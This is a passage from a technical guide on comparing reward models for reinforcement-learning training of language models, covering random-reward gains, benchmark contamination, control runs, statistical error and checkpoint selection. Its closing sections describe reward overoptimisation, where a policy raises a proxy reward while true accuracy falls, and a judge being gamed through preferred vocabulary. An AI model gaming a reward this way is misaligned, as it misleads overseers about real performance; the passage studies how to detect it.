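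The developer should first run the starting policy on the whole set of benchmarks and replace any on which it scores below about 5% or above about 90%, except those kept to detect damage. The developer should then use the same benchmarks, prompts and checkers for every reward model. With this many scores, almost any reward model will come first on something, so the developer also needs to choose the main result before training begins.

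## Contaminated benchmarks and gains from random rewards

Training a policy on random rewards can raise its MATH-500 score by more than 20 points. An improved policy is therefore weaker evidence of a good reward model. If random rewards produce most of the improvement that correct rewards do, a reward model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones could also appear to work.

### The random-reward experiment

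In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They changed only the reward between runs, and every reward was 0 or 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which answers receive a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
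| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The random reward produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, and the two final scores differed by only 7.7 points. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so it is hard to rank reward models whose policies score between these two.

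The gains were much smaller on problems that the model could not have seen. On AIME 2024, the random reward added 10.2 points and the correct reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the release of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The effect also depended on the policy. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every non-random reward, including the incorrect one. Six Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with the random, incorrect and format rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards.

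### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to behavior the model already showed before training. At that point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

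A prompt can produce a similar gain without training. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening the habit of using Python would help only some policies. Even for Qwen, this habit explains only part of the gain. Rewarding only incorrect answers that contained no Python raised the MATH-500 score as much as the original reward for incorrect answers, perhaps because it discouraged bad habits such as repetition.

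It is less obvious why a random reward would strengthen any habit. The theory that Gupta and Joshi survey predicts only drift. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a random reward raises and lowers the probability of every kind of answer equally on average.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. In their runs, GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, clipping removes further upward pushes but keeps the downward ones. Once it has fallen more than 20%, clipping does the reverse. A token that starts at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only favour it, whereas a token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Common tokens, and the habits they belong to, therefore tend to become more common.

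The runs without clipping partly support this. On average, they showed no robust improvement, and the model did not write more code. But when the researchers removed clipping from the loss, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The steadier runs avoided clipping by changing batch sizes, which also meant one-eighth as many updates.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and got a different result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to an update is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. This calculation doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because large random pushes cancel over many updates while a small consistent one accumulates.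 Their training runs are stronger evidence that clipping isn't necessary for the gains. Shao and colleagues still kept clipping as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026, and added that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Memorised problems

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows how often they did. In the table, LiveMathBench refers to a set of 100 problems released in May 2025.

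| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen had therefore almost certainly seen many of these problems before.

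A model that remembered so much should have started higher than about 50%. Wu and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' random-reward policy finished at 70.8%, so most of its apparent improvement may have come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. Shao and colleagues found that even adding a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%.

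Wu and colleagues generated a dataset of new arithmetic problems, RandomCalculation, to test random rewards without contamination. A program combines integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The researchers trained separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation.

The exact answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. The correct reward therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a reference answer b, it was

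r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant. If the reference is 100, an answer of 101 earns 0.495 and an answer of 100.1 earns 0.9495.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding the wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500.

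The experiment shows that random rewards do not help Qwen on every mathematical task, but it doesn't show that memory is the reason. Long arithmetic differs from competition problems in much more than being new to the model, so a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, and recalling a stored answer cannot explain that. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit the memory explanation better, though its problems are also harder and there are only 30 of them.

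Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside the trained model. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo2, both perplexities rose.

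They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where this restored correct answers. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Scaling certain neurons in this circuit raised or lowered performance on contaminated benchmarks. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, but Llama did not.

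This is good evidence that training changed how Qwen processes familiar problems, but weaker evidence that memory caused most of the gain, because the researchers treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked. Better formatting could have caused some of those changes. The researchers also treated MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the benchmark's truncated problems in tests by Wu and colleagues.

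### Model strength and entropy

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help policies that are already strong on the training problems. They also tested entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible answers, as a possible cause of the gains. Random rewards lowered entropy with clipping and raised it without clipping. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy alone can't explain the gains.

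A model's strength seemed to matter more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress with random rewards on past AIME problems, which were too hard for it, while the stronger QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved early in training. When trained without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150.

The researchers explain this by counting how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the average loss is

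n(G − n) / G

For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 3 when 12 are. The smaller loss may explain why stronger policies train more smoothly, but not why they improve, because the loss is also 3 when only 4 answers are correct. The loss also equals the entire signal that a perfect reward would give, so correct answers receive no upward push on average. Chen and colleagues add that wrongly rewarded answers account for less of the loss in strong policies, but this doesn't change the average push.

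They take the Llama result as evidence that contamination is not the cause. But they also describe that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so the model is a poor test of this. The run cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, so the policy may also have gained by learning to finish within that limit.

Other experiments rule out the simplest version of each explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never wrote code, on Operation and Counterfactual tasks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, yet one gained more on average than the other. Neither the quality of the answers nor luck in which ones were rewarded can explain that difference. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*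 (2026) reproduced the gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with OLMo 3, and suggests that the gain requires a narrow set of training prompts and a model that already tends to answer them correctly.

Researchers still disagree about whether clipping is necessary, how much of Qwen's gain comes from memory, and whether the gains are consistent. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse. Most plausibly, several causes contribute, in proportions that depend on the policy and the prompt. A developer can test a reward model without settling this. A random reward gives the policy nothing to learn, so any gain must come from abilities or memories the policy already had, or from how the benchmark measures them.

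### Controls to run

The first check, which needs no training, is to evaluate the starting policy with several prompts, including one with worked examples and, for a base model, one without the chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a policy trained to reason better should at least beat the starting policy given these prompts. If it doesn't, training may only have improved how the policy responds to the original prompt.

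The developer next tests each benchmark for memorisation by giving the model the first 60% of each problem and taking its most likely continuation. The developer records how often the continuation reproduces the rest of the problem exactly and how often it gives the right final answer. Giving the model the first 80% is less informative, since even Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems from that much text.

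The probe can miss memorisation if the developer uses the wrong prompt or checkpoint. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems without the chat template, but only 20.2% with it. Further training can also hide memorisation. Qwen3-8B completed 5.8% of the problems, far fewer than its base version. The developer should therefore leave out the template and also test the base model. A low result still does not rule out memorisation, because a model may have memorised a solution without memorising the question word for word.

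The random-reward control should differ from the runs with reward models only in its reward. The simplest version flips a coin for each answer. If the reward model gives continuous scores, shuffling its scores among the answers to each prompt is a closer match, because it preserves their size and spacing but removes any connection with quality. The control needs several seeds and must run for the full length of training, since gains from random rewards can come late. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the random reward added 15.6 points by step 150 and 21.4 by step 300, whereas most other rewards brought large gains within the first 50 steps.

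The format-only control rewards any answer that the checker can read, such as one with a boxed result or a complete code block. It estimates how much a policy can gain from presentation alone. If training with a reward model does no better than this control, the policy may have learned little more than how to format its answers. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as diagnostic controls.

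Finally, the comparison should include new problems, either written after the policy's training cutoff or generated for the test. Problems from a recent AIME are closer to the usual training problems, while a generator like the one behind RandomCalculation can produce enough problems for a precise score. If a reward model beats the random control on MATH-500 but not on any new problems, its advantage may depend on the policy having memorized MATH-500 problems.

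### Subtracting the random-reward gain

Suppose one team tests reward model A on policy P, and another tests reward model B on policy Q. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reward model A, policy P | Reward model B, policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with the reward model | 24 points | 9 points |
| Gain with random rewards | 20 points | 1 point |
| Difference | 4 points | 8 points |
| Gain with correct rewards | 28 points | 12 points |
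| Share of the possible advantage over random | 4/8, or 50% | 8/11, or 73% |

A looks far better than B by raw gain, but B has the larger gain after subtraction, because policy P could have achieved most of A's gain without any information from the reward.

If two reward models train the same policy, subtracting the random control's gain from both keeps their order but can change how close they look. A reward model that adds 21 points to policy P seems almost as good as A, which adds 24. Relative to the random control, which adds 20, it adds 1 point and A adds 4.

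Subtracting the gain from random rewards is only a rough correction, because gains from different causes don't simply add up. A good reward model may teach a policy to write readable answers because those answers are more often correct, and subtraction then removes some of the gain that the reward model produced. The policy can also change differently in the two runs. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, as it did with random rewards, but later wrote less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved.

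The gain from random rewards depends on the policy, prompt, algorithm and training length, so a figure from another paper can't replace a control run. This gain can be negative, and subtracting it would then make a useless reward model appear to improve a policy it had merely left unharmed. If each gain has an independent standard error of 3 points, the difference between two gains has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is more than A's advantage over random.

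The developer should therefore report the raw gains and both controls beside any corrected figure, and compare the policies problem by problem. The best place to look for anything the policy learned from the reward model is in problems that it solves reliably but the random-reward policies do not, especially if the problems are new.

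## Running the comparison and measuring differences

Two training runs can end with scores several points apart for reasons unrelated to their reward models. Treating every run alike removes some of these causes, and the developer has to measure the effect of the rest.

### The run plan

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | One checkpoint for every run |
| Prompts | The same prompts, in the same order for runs that share a random seed |
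| Sampling | The same temperature, token limit and number of answers per prompt |
| Budget | The same number of updates, with evaluations at the same steps |
| Tuning | The same number of trial runs per reward model, judged on problems outside the final test |
| Reward scale | The same method of normalisation |
| KL penalty and clipping | The same rule for every run, with the KL divergence recorded |

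Equal tuning effort matters more than identical settings. If one reward model gets ten trial runs and another gets two, the best of the ten will usually score higher than the best of the two, even when the reward models are equally good.

The same KL penalty can also treat two reward models differently. With a penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.05, and the scores of the starting policy's answers have a standard deviation of 2 under reward model A and 0.5 under reward model B. Relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty is four times as strong for B, so B's policy will stay closer to the starting point. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation before training fixes this. GRPO already divides by the standard deviation within each group.

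In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) normalised rewards within each prompt's group, even for PPO, and capped extreme rewards. For algorithms without PPO's extra network, they also multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1. They report steadier training. However, shrinking only the negative rewards changes how strongly training discourages bad answers, so a developer who does this should do it in every run.

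Their results also show that the training recipe can change the outcome. Going from one to four sampled answers per prompt gave most of the benefit of sampling more, and 16 answers lowered performance on a chat benchmark. With the same 9-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt, PPO raised the LiveCodeBench score from 21% to 24% and GRPO left it at 21%, but a single pair of runs could differ that much by chance.

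Clipping and the KL penalty affect how harmful a faulty reward appears. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. The runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but did not clip changes in token probability. In a short follow-up, restoring clipping raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

Some recipes discard groups in which every answer has the same reward. Such groups are common with a checker but rare with a scalar reward model, so the checker run may have to sample many more answers for the same number of updates. The developer should record both the number of answers sampled and the number of updates.

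A reward model that favours long answers will push its policy towards the token limit. Gupta and Joshi note that penalising cut-off answers adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. Whichever rule the developer uses for cut-off answers, they should log the average answer length and the share of answers cut off for every run. A length penalty changes the reward being tested, so the developer should report results with and without it.

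### The comparison arms

| Arm | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | The total gain from training |
| Rule-based checker as the reward | What the recipe can achieve with nearly correct rewards |
| Supervised or DPO training | Whether reinforcement learning with the reward model beats a simpler method |
| Random or shuffled rewards | The gain without any information about quality |
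| Format-only reward | The gain from presentation |

The developer needs to evaluate the starting policy themselves, since a published score may come from a different setup. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated policies that other groups had trained. The makers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the new evaluation Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and its starting policy scored 28.7%.

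The checker arm is a reference point, but a policy trained with a good reward model could outperform it, because the reward model may provide a useful signal on problems where every answer fails the check. The supervised or DPO arm should use the reward model's training data where possible. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, the DPO policy did about as well as the policies trained with the nine good reward models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on MATH-500, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. That version had much more training, so the comparison is uneven, but it is still useful to a developer choosing a model.

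The random arm matters because some policies improve even on random rewards, by strengthening habits they already had.

Testing four reward models, a checker, a random reward and a format reward with three seeds each takes 21 runs. In *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), each GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter policy took about 304 GPU-hours, so 21 such runs would take roughly 6,400 GPU-hours. Evaluation took about 3% of that paper's total compute, so sampling more answers at test time improves precision for little extra compute.

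### Noise in a benchmark score

A benchmark contains a limited sample of the problems it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score with one answer per problem as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points on 30 AIME problems and 2.2 on MATH-500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so an AIME score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%.

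Sampling K answers to each problem reduces only part of this error:

SE² = [variance of difficulty + (average variance of answers / K)] / n

Here, difficulty means the policy's chance of solving each problem. In Miller's example, these chances are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the variance of difficulty is 1/12 and the average variance of answers is 1/6. The standard errors, in points, would be:

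| Answers per problem | 30 AIME problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 1.3 |

The remaining error comes from which problems the benchmark happens to include. A common mistake is to treat 64 answers to each of 30 problems as 1,920 independent results, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of about 5.4. Problems can also be related to each other. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that treating the questions as independent made the standard error three times too small. Grouping related problems when estimating the error corrects this. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need the same correction because they come from only 12 projects.

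Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. Miller shows that on a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, it would triple the variance in difficulty across problems, because the model would get each problem either always right or always wrong.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores change when the same policy is rerun on the same benchmark. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluation seeds on the small benchmarks. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since the standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on a benchmark as small as AIME. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across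 four rounds of AIME 2024, but less than 0.6 on MATH.

Small tests can rank policies in the wrong order. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500 samples.

Evaluation settings also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw AIME scores differ by up to 8 points between computing clusters, though some of that was probably sampling noise, and by up to 15 points between temperatures. Every policy in a comparison should run on the same hardware and software, with the same prompt and a token limit high enough for it to finish. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise choosing the best temperature for each model. A developer who does this should choose it on separate problems, with the same number of trials for each policy.

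### Paired comparisons

Two policies tested on the same problems tend to do worse on the same ones, so comparing them problem by problem removes much of the error that comes from the choice of problems.

Suppose that out of 500 problems, policy A alone solves 40 and policy B alone solves 25. They get the same result on the other 435. With b and c for the two counts,

difference = (b − c) / n = 15 / 500 = 3.0 points

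SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(65 − 0.45) / 500 = 1.6 points

The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so B could still be as good as A. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is the probability that a fair coin would split the 65 disagreements at least this unevenly. If the scores were 60% and 57%, ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 3.1 points, and the 3-point difference would look like noise.

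When each policy answers each problem several times, the developer averages its scores on each problem before taking the differences between policies. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval for typical models near 50% accuracy. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing or averaging alone reduces the required gap to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. On MATH-500, Wang found that randomness in the answers usually caused more than twice as much error in paired comparisons as the choice of problems, which is why extra answers help so much there.

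Four reward models make six pairs, and testing each pair on five benchmarks makes 30 tests. If the reward models were all equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 79%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* corrects for this with the Holm method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Naming one main comparison in advance removes much of the need for these stricter thresholds.

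### Variation between training seeds

A test compares only the particular policies evaluated on it, no matter how many problems it contains. Training again with a different random seed changes the order of the prompts and the sampled answers, and can produce a noticeably different policy. To claim that one reward model is better than another, a developer needs to know whether its advantage recurs across training runs.

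In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a test on one pair of runs gave much stronger evidence of a difference than a comparison across seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a rule-based checker on different selections of problems, including a random tenth and the tenth that least activated a set of attention heads linked to reasoning. For one pair of runs, McNemar's test on GSM8K favoured the low-activation problems with p = 0.0003, but this value is doubtful because the published counts imply a score that matches none of the runs in the paper's tables. Across five paired seeds, the differences were 1.4, −0.2, 6.0, 1.9 and 0.8 points, with a mean of 2.0 (95% interval −0.9 to 4.9).

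The spread between seeds varies widely.

| Experiment | Benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, random problems | GSM8K | 0.6 points |
| Chen and colleagues, low-activation problems | GSM8K | 2.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues, low-activation problems | MATH-500 | 3.9 points |
| Code training, 7-billion-parameter policy | Hard LiveCodeBench problems | 0.7 to 1.0 points |
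| Code training, 32-billion-parameter policy | Hard LiveCodeBench problems | Below 0.5 points |

The code results come from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used three seeds for each setting. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to about six times the estimate.

For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, each reward model needs roughly

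16 × (s / d)²

seeds, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4 seeds if s is 1 point and 25 if it is 2.5.

Averaging several benchmarks and pairing seeds can reduce the noise in a comparison. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant by their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, but the three paired gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, much closer together than expected from independent runs. Three pairs are too few to show that pairing always helps this much.

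They are also too few for the sign-flip test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of differences. This test compares the average difference with the averages obtained by reversing the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three pairs and 0.0625 with five, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

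Many researchers run a single seed. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes repeated training as infeasible at its scale, notes that reporting results without repeats is the dominant practice, and gives p-values below 0.001 from resampling the test problems. Those values don't measure whether another training run would give the same result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes using three runs of one recipe to set the margin of error for judging the others. This is much better than no repeats, but the table's fourfold difference in GSM8K spread shows that one recipe's margin may not fit another. A developer with a limited budget could run every reward model once, drop those that are clearly worse, and use the remaining runs on the closest rivals.

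### Choosing a checkpoint

Reporting the best checkpoint of a run overstates its score on average. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each gives one answer to every MATH-500 problem. If the problems are evenly spread in difficulty, randomness in the answers gives each score a standard error of 1.8 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average.

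*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures the effect of checkpoint selection across 24 training setups. Choosing the best checkpoint raised the baselines' average by 1.98 points and the new methods' average by 1.71, compared with using the same fixed step for every setup. Some of this gain may be real, since a policy can get worse late in training. The two increases nearly cancel when the baselines are compared with the new methods, but several differences of less than a point changed direction. Choosing a separate best checkpoint for each benchmark added another 0.52 points, but the resulting scores do not describe any single policy.

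Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another avoids selection bias. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also shows how to measure the bias. The developer splits the test in half, chooses a checkpoint using one half, and compares the checkpoint's gain on the two halves. A larger gain on the half used to choose it indicates bias.

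Averaging the scores of several checkpoints avoids having to select one. In Wang's example on SWE-bench Verified, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised a paired difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. The average describes a stretch of training, so it is better for comparing reward models than for choosing a policy to deploy. Comparing policies at a fixed step can be unfair if one reward model's policy peaks earlier than another's, so the report should give scores for both the final and the best checkpoint.

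### Reporting pass@k with pass@1

Pass@k belongs beside pass@1 because it helps to show whether a policy has started to solve new problems, and the same sampled answers provide both. If c of a problem's N answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

For 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 0.45.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR, a policy trained with reinforcement learning, beat its starting policy on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10. For s1.1-7B, which had supervised training on worked solutions, the gain over its baseline was 5.7 points at pass@1 and 13.5 at pass@10. These figures are rough because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but they suggest that DeepScaleR mostly became more reliable, while s1.1-7B also solved problems that its baseline had rarely or never solved.

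Pass@1 and pass@256 can also differ in how consistently they rank training methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. On AIME problems, the variant was ahead at pass@1 with one of three training seeds and behind with the other two. At pass@256, it was ahead with all three, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. A reward model that makes its policy write the same solution every time could look fine at pass@1 but do badly at pass@256.

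### Correlations across reward models

Studies that relate a property of reward models to their policies' scores have one data point per reward model. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r from m reward models, the usual method converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(m − 3), and converts the results back. For r = 0.6 and 17 reward models, z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.52, which gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.84. With seven reward models, it would run from −0.28 to 0.93. Reward models from the same family are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

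Noise in the policies' scores also weakens the observed correlation. If half of the variance between scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.85 will appear as about 0.6. Running more seeds per reward model reduces this effect but doesn't add data points.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average reward at the end of training was available for every run but was a poor substitute for benchmark accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.18 across runs and 0.03 across the averages of seven training conditions. Training on the low-activation problems ended with a reward of 0.265 but gave the highest average GSM8K score, 85.8%. Training on another selection of problems ended with a reward of 0.775 and a score of 85.4%.

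This is partly because the conditions used different problems, and a policy that trains on easier ones collects more reward. With seven averages, a correlation of 0.03 has an interval from about −0.74 to 0.77, so the relationship could still be strong. These conditions all used the same checker as the reward. Final reward is an even worse basis for comparing reward models, since each has its own scale. It can also rise while the policy gets worse, as it did in Lai and colleagues' run with RRM-32B.

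### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with automatic checkers and judges, based on the problems they found in their survey.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and answer extraction settings, with the grader used for evaluation listed separately |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, whether the errors are random or systematic, and the results of attempts to fool a model-based verifier |
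| Training | An oracle score beside the training reward, final and best checkpoints, pass@k with pass@1, and seeds or variance, without treating entropy as a sign of healthy training |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, random-reward and format-reward baselines, benchmarks newer than the model, a contamination test, and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward is right according to trusted answers |
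| Data and release | Checks of the reference answers, filtering of any training examples copied from another model, and the verdicts and code |

A scalar reward model has no false positive rate because it doesn't label answers correct or incorrect. A developer can instead report how often it scores a wrong answer above a correct one for the same problem, measured on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The protocol also leaves out several settings that can change a comparison of reward models: the reward normalisation, the KL penalty, clipping, the policy's token limit and the number of trial runs for each reward model.

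## Measuring overoptimisation

Two reward models can raise a policy to the same peak accuracy but differ in whether the policy stays there as training continues. Suppose that training with reward model A raises a policy's MATH-500 accuracy from 50% to 60%, where it stays. Training with reward model B also reaches 60%, but accuracy falls to 51% a few hundred steps later. A and B look equal if the developer compares best checkpoints, but B looks almost useless if the developer compares final ones. A is much safer for later training on problems without an answer key, where the developer would not see accuracy fall. Comparing the reward models' ranking accuracy may not reveal this difference, since Wen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimisation.

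### Recording a training run

At regular intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint and has it answer a fixed set of problems kept out of training. The reward model and the checker score the same answers, which gives the proxy reward and the oracle score. The developer also records the KL divergence from the starting policy. Its estimate is the average, over answers y sampled from the checkpoint, of

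log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

where π is the checkpoint and π₀ the starting policy. An invented run with reward model B might look like this.

| Step | KL (nats) | Accuracy predicted from the proxy reward | Actual accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 58% | 56% | 2 |
| 200 | 8 | 67% | 60% | 7 |
| 300 | 18 | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| 400 | 32 | 79% | 51% | 28 |

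The developer would report a peak of 60% at a KL divergence of 8 nats, a decline of 9 points by step 400, and a gap that grows from 7 points at the peak to 28 at the end.

The third column is there because the gap between proxy and oracle means little until both are on a common scale, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. With checked answers, the developer can fit a curve that converts each reward into the probability that the answer is correct. The fit should use only the starting policy's answers and stay fixed for the whole run. Wahi also suggests subtracting the starting gap from later gaps, since overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm. The developer should still report the proxy reward and the oracle score separately.

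Wahi's sign of overoptimisation is a step at which the proxy reward rises and the true score falls. On a benchmark of 500 problems, a small fall between neighbouring checkpoints is often noise, so comparing the highest-scoring checkpoint with the final one, problem by problem, is better. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint on one half of the problems and measuring the decline on the other half keeps selection bias from exaggerating the decline.

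The sign also misses runs in which the oracle score merely stalls. Wahi describes an automatic prompt revision that raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change.

### Two laws for the oracle score

Gao and colleagues measured whole curves of this kind and found that two short formulas describe them. Their gold reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward was

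best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a mostly describes how fast the policy improves at first, and b how much overoptimisation reduces the gain. The researchers used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

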